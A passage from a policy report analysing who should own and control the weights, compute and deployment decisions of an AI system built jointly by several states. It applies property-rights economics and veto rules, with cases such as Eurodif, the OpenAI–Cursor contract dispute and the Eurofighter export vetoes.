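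Logs are easy to overlook because they accumulate only after the system is running. If L hosts the model, L may learn from the logs what P's defence ministry has been asking. L can also use them to train the next system without taking anything from P's own records.

Algorithmic know-how (which methods work and which have failed) is valuable partly because it outlasts any one model. OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 contract treats it separately from the models themselves. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, while its rights to models continue through 2032. The contract also counts models meant only for internal use as research, so OpenAI's decision about what to release can affect which rules apply to a model.

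Much of this know-how is in people's heads. No treaty can make the researchers anyone's property, and they can't do two jobs at once any more than a chip can. P's team will gradually pass its knowledge to L's staff, but P can protect itself by having its own people work on each important part of the system. The treaty could guarantee this staffing.

### Who has title to the weights?

It isn't clear that the law treats model weights as property, even though companies spend enormous sums training them. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in September, considers weights unlikely to qualify for US copyright because they are produced by a training process rather than a human author. Patents are also unlikely, since US law doesn't allow patents on bare numbers. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely decided that copyright protects weights. The position in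 France seems similar. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by a French law firm, concludes that no single intellectual property right covers a trained model and that companies must rely mainly on trade secrecy to protect the weights.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but it doesn't stop a rival from developing the same thing independently or working it out by reverse engineering. Giving each member a copy of the weights is therefore a legal risk as well as a practical one, because one careless member could let them become public and all the others would lose their trade secret protection.

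Trade secret law may also favor the host. Mondaq's *Developing an IP strategy for protecting AI assets and outputs* bases ownership of a trade secret on lawful possession, not on who created it. Beck Reed Riden's *Who owns an AI generated trade secret* finds that the most likely owner of a secret produced by an AI system is whoever deploys the system, maintains the computing infrastructure and keeps the information secret. If a court reasoned the same way about weights, L could have the strongest claim simply because the project used its data centre and security staff. P and Q would have to rely on the treaty.

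Companies already use contracts to claim what copyright and patents don't give them. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, explains how the usual clauses fit together. The vendor sells access to a service, so the customer never acquires the system. The customer owns only the outputs, which the contract defines narrowly. The vendor keeps all improvements, regardless of whose data made them possible, and every right the contract doesn't mention. The customer may not use the outputs to train a competing model.

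In the essay's example, a bank licenses a fraud detection system and improves it with its own transaction records. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. P could end up in the bank's position if the treaty described the AI as a service that L provides and reserved all other rights to the provider. L would then be the sole owner, in this report's sense, even if the treaty never used the word "owner".

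Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these clauses are enforceable, because a company may have no property right to license and federal copyright law may override a state-law contract that recreates such a right. They found in 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sought damages or a court order. Developers still write such terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes licences for downloadable models that limit commercial use or volume, or forbid using the model to develop a competitor.

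US courts disagree about how far these contracts can go. *Shadow Derivatives* contrasts a ruling that upheld limits on the use of an uncopyrightable database with one that refused to enforce a contract restricting the copying of software. The court in the database case reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, which would be a serious weakness for the project. If Q gave the weights to an outside company, L and P could complain that Q had broken the treaty, but the treaty would not bind the company. They would probably need trade secret law to act against it.

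### What co-owners may do without asking

The members might try to avoid assigning control of each part separately by declaring that they own everything together. The effect of that declaration depends on default rules, which differ between countries and types of property.

Under section 262 of the US Patent Act, each co-owner of a patent may make, use and sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise. US courts also let each co-owner license the patent to outsiders. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a company facing a patent lawsuit obtained a licence from a man who had helped to invent part of the device. The court held that he co-owned the whole patent, although he had contributed to only two of its claims. The lawsuit could not go ahead because he would not join it.

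British patent law gives co-owners less freedom. Under section 36 of the Patents Act 1977, each co-owner may use the invention for its own benefit, but none may license it or sell a share of the patent without the others' consent. Japan has a similar rule. US copyright law falls in between, since a co-owner may grant non-exclusive licences alone but must share the profits.

Suppose the project held a patent on its training method, and a fourth state offered Q money for a licence. Under the US rule, Q could accept and keep the money, while under the British rule, either L or P could block the deal. Neither rule would let Q stop L from using the method, so neither is joint ownership as this report uses the term, which gives every owner a veto over any use.

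The members can't count on either rule for the weights. The federal trade secret statute defines an owner but doesn't set out what co-owners may do without each other's consent. A treaty that merely called the weights "jointly owned" would leave open whether each member could run them, license them or stop the others from doing so, and L would have the file in the meantime.

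## How do dependent parties fare when one partner owns everything?

If L is going to hold the file anyway, the members could make L the owner of the weights and compute and let it make every deployment decision. One advantage is speed. If the system turns out to be good at finding flaws in power grids, L can decide the same day whose grids to repair first, and no member can delay the repair until it gets something else it wants. L can also halt a training run at once, but it can just as quickly continue one that P thinks is dangerous.

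Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, add two advantages of having one party at the centre. Ten members need ten lines of communication if they all deal with a central hub, but ninety if they deal directly with one another. The hub is also better at enforcing agreements, because it can shut a member out of the whole network, whereas an ordinary member can withhold only its own assets. This power could help or hurt a dependent party. L could threaten exclusion to stop Q from leaking the weights, but could also use that threat against P when the two renegotiate.

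### When central ownership creates more value

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig asked whether very capable AI will move decisions within firms from local managers to headquarters. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café in a chain. As in Hart and Moore's model, everyone invests before a full contract is possible, and the Shapley value then divides the proceeds. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. The managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part.

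Two numbers decide the comparison. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that investment's return that a manager who owned a café could get without headquarters. Let m be what a little more investment adds when one manager and headquarters run one café, and G what it adds when all three cooperate. The manager's return is then:

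- G/3 + λm/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- G/3 + m/6 + αm/2 if the manager owns one

The first is larger whenever λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more as the owner, so above this threshold central ownership creates more value. Below it, central ownership can still create more value if headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers' investments.

In the joint project, L is the headquarters and P and Q are the managers. The coordination gain could be large, because one training run on everyone's chips may produce a much better model than three smaller runs. Local autonomy is what P could achieve with its own data centre and no help from L. If P could get half the return alone, the coordination gain would have to exceed 2.5 to justify central ownership. Once P has closed its programme and its team has dispersed, it might get only a tenth of the return alone, and the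 threshold would fall to 1.3.

P's dependence therefore strengthens the efficiency case for giving L everything, but it also weakens P in any later dispute. The model may overstate the efficiency case because it leaves out the possibility of P and Q running a data centre together without L.

### Knowledge that moves into the system

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge people have about their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build this into their model by assuming that each manager knows something nobody else can learn, and that the café is useless without that knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning a café it can't run without the manager. A manager who owns the café has something to fall back on if negotiations fail, and so invests more. Local ownership is therefore better, which agrees with Hart and Moore's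 rule that an indispensable party should own the asset.

Knowledge of this kind could be worth as much to P as owning the AI. Suppose L is the owner, but only P's specialists can tell whether a new version is fit to run, and nobody can use the AI without them. Without P, L could get only its 20, whether or not Q took part. L and P together could get 90, and all three could get 120. The Shapley value gives P 45, L 65 and Q 10, the same shares they would get if P owned the AI and needed L's engineers to run it. If L learns to manage without P's specialists, P's share drops to the 15 it gets in the basic example.

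Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more knowledge transferable. Software can already turn old records into searchable data, and AI systems can study recordings and transcripts of people's work to learn skills that those people find hard to put into words. AI systems also find patterns that no person could list. All of this knowledge can be stored in databases or model weights, which the owner can copy at almost no cost. Once the managers' knowledge can move, who should own the cafés again depends on the coordination gain and local autonomy.

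The process could be especially quick in a joint AI project, because the specialists would be working on the system that can absorb their skills. If P expects this, it has a reason to withhold some of its knowledge.

The limited attention of headquarters has also protected local decision-makers. With N managers, of whose assets headquarters can handle only K, central ownership is more efficient if

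λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten members and local autonomy of 0.1, the coordination gain must exceed about 2.24 if the centre can keep track of five members' assets. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, the threshold falls to 1.12.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their argument with examples from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder described the new division of labor: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." From 1987, Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These examples make the mechanism believable, but store managers could be told what to do, and a government that has joined a project by treaty may be harder to instruct.

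There are also limits to how much knowledge AI can take over. Current systems often do badly on rare cases with little data, and P's specialists might remain indispensable for those. Laws may keep some data or decisions local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that knowledge can also move the other way, since managers may gain access to what only headquarters once knew. For example, an AI that had learned what L's engineers know could help P run the system without them, but P would need access to that AI, which L owns.

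### What each party would invest

Sole ownership strengthens the owner's incentives most. Suppose L, P and Q can each make an investment that adds x to the project's value and costs x²/2. The ideal investment for each is x = 1, where one more unit costs as much as it adds. Each investment then adds 1 and costs 0.5, so the total surplus from all three is 1.5.

If L owns everything, it keeps the full return on its own investment and chooses x = 1. P and Q keep half of what they add if their contributions are personal, so each chooses 0.5. If their contributions are embodied, they keep nothing and don't invest.

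| L owns everything, and P's and Q's contributions are | L invests | P and Q each invest | Total surplus | L ends up with | P and Q each end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Embodied | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With personal contributions, the project loses only a sixth of the possible surplus, and L gets 80 percent of the rest. This is fairly good for the project but poor for P and Q. With embodied contributions, the project loses two thirds of the possible surplus, and L also does worse than it would have if the others had invested.

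The treaty can avoid some of this loss by specifying contributions that are easy to check, such as a number of chip-hours or a quantity of data. Requiring P to deliver its best data, or to spend months cleaning it, would be much harder, and P will skimp on these contributions. Sole ownership by L is therefore harder to defend if the project depends on such data.

### Who should the owner be?

This theory usually gives ownership to the party whose investment is most productive, which in the joint project is probably L. Schmitz (2013), in *Bargaining Position, Bargaining Power, and the Property Rights Approach*, shows that this answer depends on how the parties divide the gains from an agreement. He distinguishes bargaining position, what a party would get if talks failed, from bargaining power, its share of the extra value that an agreement creates. Ownership improves a party's bargaining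 position, and most models assume that the two sides have equal bargaining power.

Suppose L and P are the only parties. Let π be L's bargaining power and β the productivity of P's investment relative to L's. Schmitz's formulas then reduce to a simple rule:

L should own the AI if 1 − π > βπ, and P should own it if 1 − π < βπ.

With equal bargaining power, the more productive investor should be the owner. In one of Schmitz's examples, P is 0.6 times as productive as L but should still be the owner if L's bargaining power exceeds 0.625. If L's power were 0.75, P should own the AI as long as P was more than a third as productive as L. A strong bargainer already keeps most of what its investment adds, so ownership improves its incentives less than it improves a weak bargainer's.

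A dependent party is likely to be a weak bargainer. In a common model of bargaining, in which two sides take turns making offers, the side that loses less by waiting gets more. L may be able to wait a year for an agreement, while P's hospitals need the system every day.

But Schmitz assumes that an owner can still earn something from the asset if the other party leaves. P can't if only L's engineers can run the AI, so ownership doesn't improve its incentives. His result therefore applies best to a partner that has little bargaining power but has kept enough engineers to run the system alone. By closing its programme, P weakens the efficiency argument for making it the owner.

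Safety needs a different analysis because all the members benefit from a safer AI, whoever owns it. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2001) studied investments in projects such as schools, which people can value without owning. They found that the party that values the benefits most should be the owner, even if another party's investment is more productive.

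Suppose each unit of safety work is worth 1 to L and 3 to P, perhaps because P has more to lose from an accident. If they fall out, half of the owner's safety work survives and the other party's work is lost. They divide the gains from agreement equally. Each party then gets the following return on one more unit of its own safety work:

| Owner | Return to L | Return to P |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1.5 | 2 |
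| P | 2 | 2.5 |

Both parties have more reason to work on safety when P is the owner. P has more reason because it places a high value on the work that survives a breakdown. When L is the owner, its safety work makes a breakdown less bad for P, so P will pay less to avoid one, which discourages L from doing that work. Even if P could do no useful safety work without L, moving ownership away from L would still raise L's return from 1.5 to 2.

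This is a good argument for giving a safety-minded member control over safety decisions, such as whether a model has passed its tests. It doesn't extend to access or licensing income, because an owner can keep others from enjoying those. The argument also works only if the members know who values safety most, and each would have a reason to claim to be that member. Some might want control of the tests mainly to delay a product that competes with their own.

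### Can a partner without control protect itself?

If L remains the sole owner, the treaty can still give P guaranteed access, a share in the project's income, or a seat on its board.

Guaranteed access would help the most if it continued during a dispute. If P could earn 10 by using the AI without L's agreement, its share in the Shapley calculation would rise from 15 to 20, the same as if it had kept its old programme running. Guaranteed access would also improve incentives to invest. If it let P and Q each obtain, without L's consent, 40 percent of what their personal contributions add, they would keep 70 percent of the return instead of half. Total surplus in the investment example would rise from 1.25 to 1.41, and L would still invest as much as before.

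Equity can help when contributions are embodied, since sole ownership otherwise gives P and Q nothing for them. If L got half of the project's income and P and Q got a quarter each, L would invest 0.5 instead of 1, and P and Q would each invest 0.25 instead of nothing. The surplus would rise from 0.5 to about 0.81. But this assumes that all of the value appears as income, which it wouldn't.

A minority board seat changes neither calculation, because L can still use the AI without P's consent. It might still give P early warning of L's plans for a successor.

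Iran indirectly held both shares and a seat in Eurodif, a consortium France organized to enrich uranium at a plant on French soil. In 1974, under the shah, Iran lent $1 billion as part of its nuclear agreements with France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reproduces an account in which a company called Sofidif held 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran held 40 percent of Sofidif, giving Iran about a tenth of Eurodif.

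After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government repudiated the agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, Ayatollah Khomeini was at first not interested in nuclear power, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. Iran demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed payment for enrichment services that the shah had ordered and Iran had cancelled. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) records that the French courts considered whether the other side could freeze the loan repayments owed to Iran. France therefore had the plant on its territory and Iran's money within reach of its courts.

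The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French press reports that Iran asked for enriched uranium in July 1991 as a condition of a settlement, and that France refused. The two sides settled at the end of the year, and the Arms Control Association puts Iran's reimbursement at $1.6 billion. Iran also remained an indirect shareholder in Eurodif. But a French-language note posted by Akhbarboom says the 1991 accords gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could only take part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends.

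Iran's equity gave it a lasting claim to money but not the enriched uranium, which was presumably the reason to buy into the plant. Eurodif is not a clear case of hold-up, though. Iran had walked away first, and in 1991 it had no working nuclear power station, so France had reason to be suspicious about what the uranium was for. L could have similar worries about P after a coup or an election, and P's shares would then do little to protect its access to the AI.

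Contractual access can also be insecure, because a provider may be able to cancel when the dependent company changes owners. Cursor, a coding tool that offers AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, faced this in 2026. In August, SpaceX, which is controlled by Elon Musk and owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to end the contract and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks, and it would not supply Cursor with future models in the meantime.

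OpenAI therefore used a specific right, and said it did so because it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, not for commercial reasons. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. The admission concerned distillation. An owner that shares access takes a real risk, so L would probably insist on a similar clause. Much would then depend on who decided whether P had broken the rules.

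The shutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on November 12 without setting a new deadline. SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build by the time the companies announced a new agreement on December 2. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. It also gives Grok Build access to the GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

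Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If either guess is right, Cursor's users kept their access because OpenAI also stood to lose from a cutoff.

Cursor also had other suppliers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" but put OpenAI's models at only about 5 percent of user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude models in Cursor. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI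 is leaving Cursor in November* notes that this would not have worked with features such as autocomplete and cloud agents.

The law might not have helped much if the talks had failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them. P would be much worse off than Cursor, because it would have no second supplier inside the project and could not rebuild a frontier programme in eleven weeks. Its treaty would need to cover successor models and continue access during disputes between members over an alleged breach, though L would still operate the servers.

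## Does a veto for every party protect the dependent ones?

Shares, contracts and board seats all leave L free to use the AI when P objects. Joint ownership removes that freedom by giving all three members a veto over any use. The treaty would have to grant this veto explicitly, because the default rules for co-owned patents do not.

If every party has a veto, they can use the AI only when all three agree. L can still earn 20 alone, and the three together can earn 120, so an agreement adds 100. Because each party is equally necessary, the Shapley value gives each a third of that 100. L ends up with 53.3, and P and Q with 33.3 each, more than double the 15 they each get when L owns everything. P would get 45 as sole owner, but Q would then get only 10. Of the arrangements considered so far, unanimity gives P and Q the largest combined share. It also gives the most to whichever of them gets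 less.

P and Q also lose less by closing their programmes under this rule. Each would get 36.7 if both programmes had kept running, so each loses 3.3 by closing them, compared with 5 when L is the owner.

The veto protects P and Q less when L has better alternatives. If L could get 60 without the others, perhaps by training a rival model on its own chips, P and Q would get 20 each. A veto over the joint AI doesn't stop L from building another one, so the treaty would also have to cover successors.

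A veto for every member can also keep small parties out. Without Q, L and P could earn 90 together and, with a veto each, would get 55 and 35. With Q, they get 53.3 and 33.3, so both are slightly worse off even though Q adds 30. They would gain from admitting Q only if it added more than 35 or paid to join. If Q added only 3, it would still get 24.3 with a veto. L and P might foresee this and offer Q a customer contract instead of membership.

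### One veto per asset

Giving every party a veto conflicts with Hart and Moore's Proposition 4, under which no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. Suppose L, P and Q each have a veto over the AI, and P and Q give theirs up, which makes L the sole owner. The full group can still use the AI, and now L can also use it alone or with just one of the others. Everyone's skills are therefore useful in more groups than before.

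With three vetoes, P collects what its research team adds only in the orders where P arrives last, which are a third of them. The team costs 8 and adds 12, but P receives only 4 of that 12, compared with 6 when L is the owner. If P and Q give up their vetoes, L's return on its own work rises from a third of what that work adds to all of it.

After giving up its veto, P therefore keeps more of each extra unit it contributes, but its total share falls from 33.3 to 15. Proposition 4 covers only how much P keeps of each extra unit.

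The earlier investment example, in which an investment of x adds x and costs x²/2, gives the following results:

| Who controls the AI, and what P and Q contribute | L invests | P and Q each invest | Total surplus | L ends up with | P and Q each end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L alone, personal contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| L alone, embodied contributions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
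| All three by veto, either kind | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the kind of contribution makes no difference because no party can use anything without the other two. Each party keeps a third of what it adds, and the project loses almost half of the possible surplus of 1.5. The loss grows with the number of members. If ten members each had a veto, each would keep a tenth of what it added, and the project would produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

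### Contributions that stay in the weights

The table also supports Hart and Moore's caveat that Proposition 4 may fail for embodied contributions, since the 0.83 under unanimity is higher than the 0.5 under sole ownership. When P gives up its veto, L can use P's data without P, so P's return on the data falls from a third to nothing and P stops improving it. L invests three times as much, but that does not make up for what P and Q stop doing.

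Most real contributions would be partly personal and partly embodied. With these numbers, three vetoes produce more than ownership by L once about 63 percent of what P and Q contribute stays in the asset. If everything is embodied, L would lose 0.22 from a switch to three vetoes, while P and Q would gain 0.28 each, so they could compensate L and still gain.

Contributions to model weights probably lie above that line. Training turns P's data into small changes across all the weights, so nobody can later separate P's part and return it. P can withdraw its database, but what training extracted from it stays in the model. The only way to be confident of removing its effect would be to retrain the model without that data. The skills of P's researchers become part of the model more gradually.

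The treaty can secure chip-hours directly, so a veto is needed only to encourage contributions that the treaty can't specify, such as well-cleaned data or candid advice. These contributions lose value when a new model replaces the old one, unless the new model reuses the same data and code, which it probably would.

Even so, embodied contributions do not always justify a veto. Schmitz (2013), in *Investments in Physical Capital, Relationship-Specificity, and the Property Rights Approach*, studied two parties whose contributions are entirely embodied. If P's contributions are 0.7 times as productive as L's, mutual vetoes beat ownership by L only when L could get more than about 68 percent of the asset's value without P. Below that threshold, P's contributions do little to strengthen L's bargaining position, and L should be the owner. If P's contributions are less than about 0.58 times as productive,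 L should own the AI regardless of how much value L could get without P.

Schmitz then let the parties choose how much the owner could achieve alone. At 0.7 they would make L the owner and limit what it could achieve without P to about 34 percent of the value. L and P might arrange this by having the AI depend on a stream of fresh data that P controls. The result is only about 4 percent better than mutual vetoes.

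Gattai and Natale (2014), in *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, add another limit on the value of a veto. If a project has two assets and each party's contributions improve only one of them, giving each party its own asset works better than a shared veto over both. Separate ownership stops either party from using the other's contributions on its own, and leaves both with an asset to fall back on. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for an asset that the members cannot divide.

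### When later theorists favor a veto

Joint ventures are common in business, which is a problem for a theory that rules them out. Gattai and Natale survey more than twenty papers that change one of the theory's assumptions and find that mutual vetoes can make sense. Several of the changed assumptions fit an AI project.

Vetoes can encourage parties to share know-how. Stephanie Rosenkranz and Schmitz modelled two parties who share something like a patent and choose how much know-how to reveal to each other. Without vetoes, whatever P teaches L makes L better at using the patent alone, which lets L bargain harder. With vetoes, L can't use the patent alone, so P can teach freely. If disclosure matters enough, the benefits of vetoes outweigh their drawbacks. This would ease the worry that P's specialists will hold back what they know from a system that L owns. In a later version of the model,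 the parties start with vetoes and drop them once they have shared the know-how.

Private information can have a similar effect. Schmitz (2008), in *Joint ownership and the hold-up problem under asymmetric information*, found that joint ownership can be best when the parties privately know what they could get on their own. Suppose L owns the AI and can earn 90 with P's help. L knows whether it could earn 30 or 80 without P, while P thinks the two equally likely. If P can make one final offer, it does best to offer L 30 and keep 60. L refuses if it could earn 80 alone, so half the time they lose the extra 10 that a deal would have brought. With mutual vetoes, L can get nothing from the AI alone, and P knows it, so they don't lose the deal this way.

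Negotiation also takes money and time. In Müller and Schmitz (2016), *Transaction costs and the property rights approach*, each side must pay to prepare before talks can begin, and does so only if its half of the gain covers the cost. Suppose L and P can earn 100 together, and L can earn 70 alone as owner. Preparing costs P 20 and L 5. An agreement adds 30, so P would get only 15. P therefore doesn't prepare, and the total stays at 70. If both have vetoes, neither can earn anything alone, so an agreement adds 100. Each side can expect 50, so both prepare, and the total after costs is 75. Vetoes help here because they make disagreement bad enough that both sides choose to negotiate.

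*Incomplete Contracts, Limited Liability, and the Optimality of Joint Ownership* (Schmitz, 2019) makes a different argument for vetoes. In its model, a sponsor hires a research unit that has no money of its own. The sponsor can pay a bonus for success but can't fine the unit for failure, so the bonus must be large enough to make hard work worthwhile. If hard work costs the unit 1 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent, the smallest sufficient bonus is 2.5, which leaves the unit an expected profit of 1.

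If the unit controls the project, it can bring in experienced staff who would succeed 60 percent of the time without working hard. The bonus must then rise to 5, and the unit's profit rises to 3. A sponsor in control would instead choose staff who succeed only 20 percent of the time without working hard, which cuts the unit's profit to a third. In both cases the chance of success with hard work is still 80 percent, so reshuffling the team is pure waste. When each side can veto changes, neither proposes them. L, P and Q could presumably afford penalties, so this argument applies better to a project that hires a small specialist laboratory.

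The remaining argument depends on the parties dealing with each other repeatedly. Maija Halonen argued in 2002 that joint ownership can support cooperation because partners who share vetoes will invest very little if they fall out, and that prospect discourages cheating. But joint ownership also increases the gain from cheating, so the result holds only when investment does not respond much to the investor's share.

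Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Halonen's partners stay together after a betrayal but stop cooperating, while Blonski and Herbold's partners separate and have to settle who gets the assets. In their example, two partners earn a surplus of 17 per period by cooperating and 9 after separating. Cooperating is therefore worth 8 more per period, or 80 in today's terms if they value each period at 90 percent of the one before. If they own the asset jointly and settling who gets it would cost 10, a break-up costs them 90. Blonski and Herbold apply the same logic to Brexit, where the number of shared matters made leaving the European Union expensive.

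The two accounts can give different answers for the same facts. One partner in the example can spend 3 on making the asset more useful outside the relationship, which adds nothing inside it. If cooperation fails, he does this as sole owner, and the surplus falls from 17 to 11. With vetoes he does not, and it falls only to 14. Vetoes are therefore better in a single round, but sole ownership is the stronger deterrent in Halonen's setting, because a betrayal reduces the surplus by 6 per period instead of 3. If the partners would separate, vetoes deter more.

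States that fell out over an AI project would probably separate, which favors Blonski and Herbold's version. But their result also requires patient partners. If L thinks a lead in the next year will settle its position for good, it will give little weight to the cooperation it loses afterwards. Separation would also mostly hurt P and Q, which have no programmes left, although the veto is supposed to restrain L.

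### Shares instead of vetoes

These arguments compare a mutual veto with sole ownership. Schmitz (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives*, added a third possibility, in which each party owns a fraction of the asset. If negotiations fail, each party gets its fraction of the value the asset has for that party. A lottery in which each party's chance of becoming sole owner equals its share would have the same effect. Schmitz found that some division into shares always does at least as well as a mutual veto.

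The reason is that a share gives its holder something to fall back on, and a veto gives neither side anything. Take two parties that value the asset equally, face the investment costs used above, and split it in half. If P improves the asset with data, both fallbacks rise by the same amount, so neither gains a bargaining advantage and P keeps half the return, as it would with a veto. If P instead contributes a skill that it can take away, only its own fallback rises, and it keeps three quarters. The surplus in each case is:

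| | Sole owner | Mutual veto | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contributions | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Embodied contributions | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Shares tie with the veto only when every contribution is embodied. If the parties value the asset differently, the share that guarantees this result for party A is

r = v(B) / (v(A) + v(B))

where v(A) and v(B) are the parties' values for the whole asset. If the AI is worth twice as much to L as to P, L gets a third and P two thirds. Each embodied contribution then raises L's fallback by 2 × 1/3 and P's by 1 × 2/3, which are equal. The party that values the AI less needs the larger share, which is convenient for a dependent party that also happens to have fewer uses for the system.

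It is hard to say what two thirds of an AI would be in practice. The parties could divide chip-hours by percentage, but nobody can run two thirds of a set of weights, and few governments would accept a lottery over who keeps them. The asset in the model also ends up with a single party, whereas P wants lasting access. The 2017 result still undermines the usual argument for vetoes, because it shows that the gain from embodied contributions comes from preventing one side from leaving with them. Other rules can do that without leaving everyone with nothing. A majority rule, for instance, would let the project continue when one member refuses.

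### What happens while nobody agrees

Most of this literature assumes that a veto stops everything, so each party gets nothing from the asset until they agree. In the 2019 model, the original project continues and a veto blocks only changes to it. A treaty could do either, and the choice makes a large difference to P.

Suppose the AI is already running and L, P and Q receive 90, 15 and 15 from it. They discover a new use worth 24, which needs unanimous consent. If the system keeps running during the talks, only the 24 is at stake. P gets a third of it and ends up with 23. If the treaty keeps the same veto but suspends all use until everyone agrees, the whole 144 is at stake, less the 20 that L can get elsewhere. P then ends up with 41.3 and L with 61.3.

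A veto over new decisions is stronger when the decision is large. If the members have to agree before they train a successor worth another 120, P's third comes to 40, even if the current system never stops. The veto works only if L can't train the successor outside the project. L would also have an incentive to present each step as routine operation, which needs no consent. Someone has to decide whether a small model trained on the large one's outputs is a new system or an update, and if L decides, P may never get to use its veto.

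Suspending everything would, however, favor the side that loses less by waiting, which is probably L. If the two sides take turns making offers, and with each round of delay L loses 5 percent of the value at stake and P loses 20 percent, L gets five sixths of the gain when it makes the first offer. A dependent party could therefore have the right to shut everything down but be unable to bear the losses from using it. Keeping a fixed level of service running for every member, while stopping new training and new customers, would protect P's hospitals and keep much of the pressure on L.

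For safety decisions, the default determines who has the veto. When a test goes badly and P wants to halt a training run, a rule that requires unanimous consent to stop gives the veto to L, because the run continues until L agrees. A rule that requires unanimous consent to continue gives it to P. Each rule favors the member that prefers the default, even though both look even-handed in a treaty. Urgent repairs to power grids raise the same problem, because a single refusal could delay them.

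Vetoes therefore tend to work better for selected decisions than for every use of an asset. Lenders, for example, seldom run the companies they lend to, but *When Should Control Be Shared?* points out that loan contracts often restrict management's right to sell assets. P could have a similar veto over licensing to outsiders, publishing the weights and each new training run, while L remains free to handle daily operation.

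### The Eurofighter's export vetoes

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain have built the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, on terms that in effect give each of them a veto over exports. Each country makes parts that the others don't. Germany makes the centre of the fuselage, for example, so Britain can't sell a jet abroad without a German export licence for those parts. Any partner can block another's sale by refusing a licence.

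Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons through Britain in 2007 and signed a memorandum for 48 more in March 2018. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and Germany halted arms exports to the kingdom. Germany blocked the sale of the new jets until January 2024, when its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced that the government would no longer oppose it, citing Saudi Arabia's part in shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. By then Saudi Arabia had asked about the French Rafale, and at the end of 2025 it had still not signed a contract for the 48 Typhoons.

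The Turkish sale moved faster. In November 2023 Turkey's defence minister said his country wanted 40 Typhoons and that Britain and Spain were in favor, but Germany had not yet agreed. Germany approved the sale in July 2025, after a change of government, and in October Britain signed a contract to sell Turkey 20 jets for about £8 billion.

Germany could hold out for more than five years in the Saudi case because it lost relatively little from the deadlock. All four air forces went on flying their own jets, and most of the loss fell on Britain, which led the sale and needed export orders to keep its assembly line busy. Germany also objected to Saudi Arabia's conduct and the war in Yemen, not to its own share of the proceeds. A bargaining model that divides a sum of money does not capture a veto meant to stop a partner from doing something with the joint product that the vetoing party finds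 unacceptable.

P may want the same veto when a fourth state offers money for access to the AI. It would be in a position like Germany's, since its own service would continue while it refused. But if P needed the others' approval, for example to move its hospitals to a newer model, any of them could make it wait, and a delay as long as the Saudi one would span several generations of AI models.

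## Can control be divided without giving everyone a veto?

Distributed ownership spreads control among the members instead of giving each a veto over everything. One form is a voting rule. If any three of the four Typhoon partners could have approved an export, Germany could not have held up the Saudi sale by itself. The members can also assign different assets to different members, or give each member a copy of the weights.

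### Any two of three

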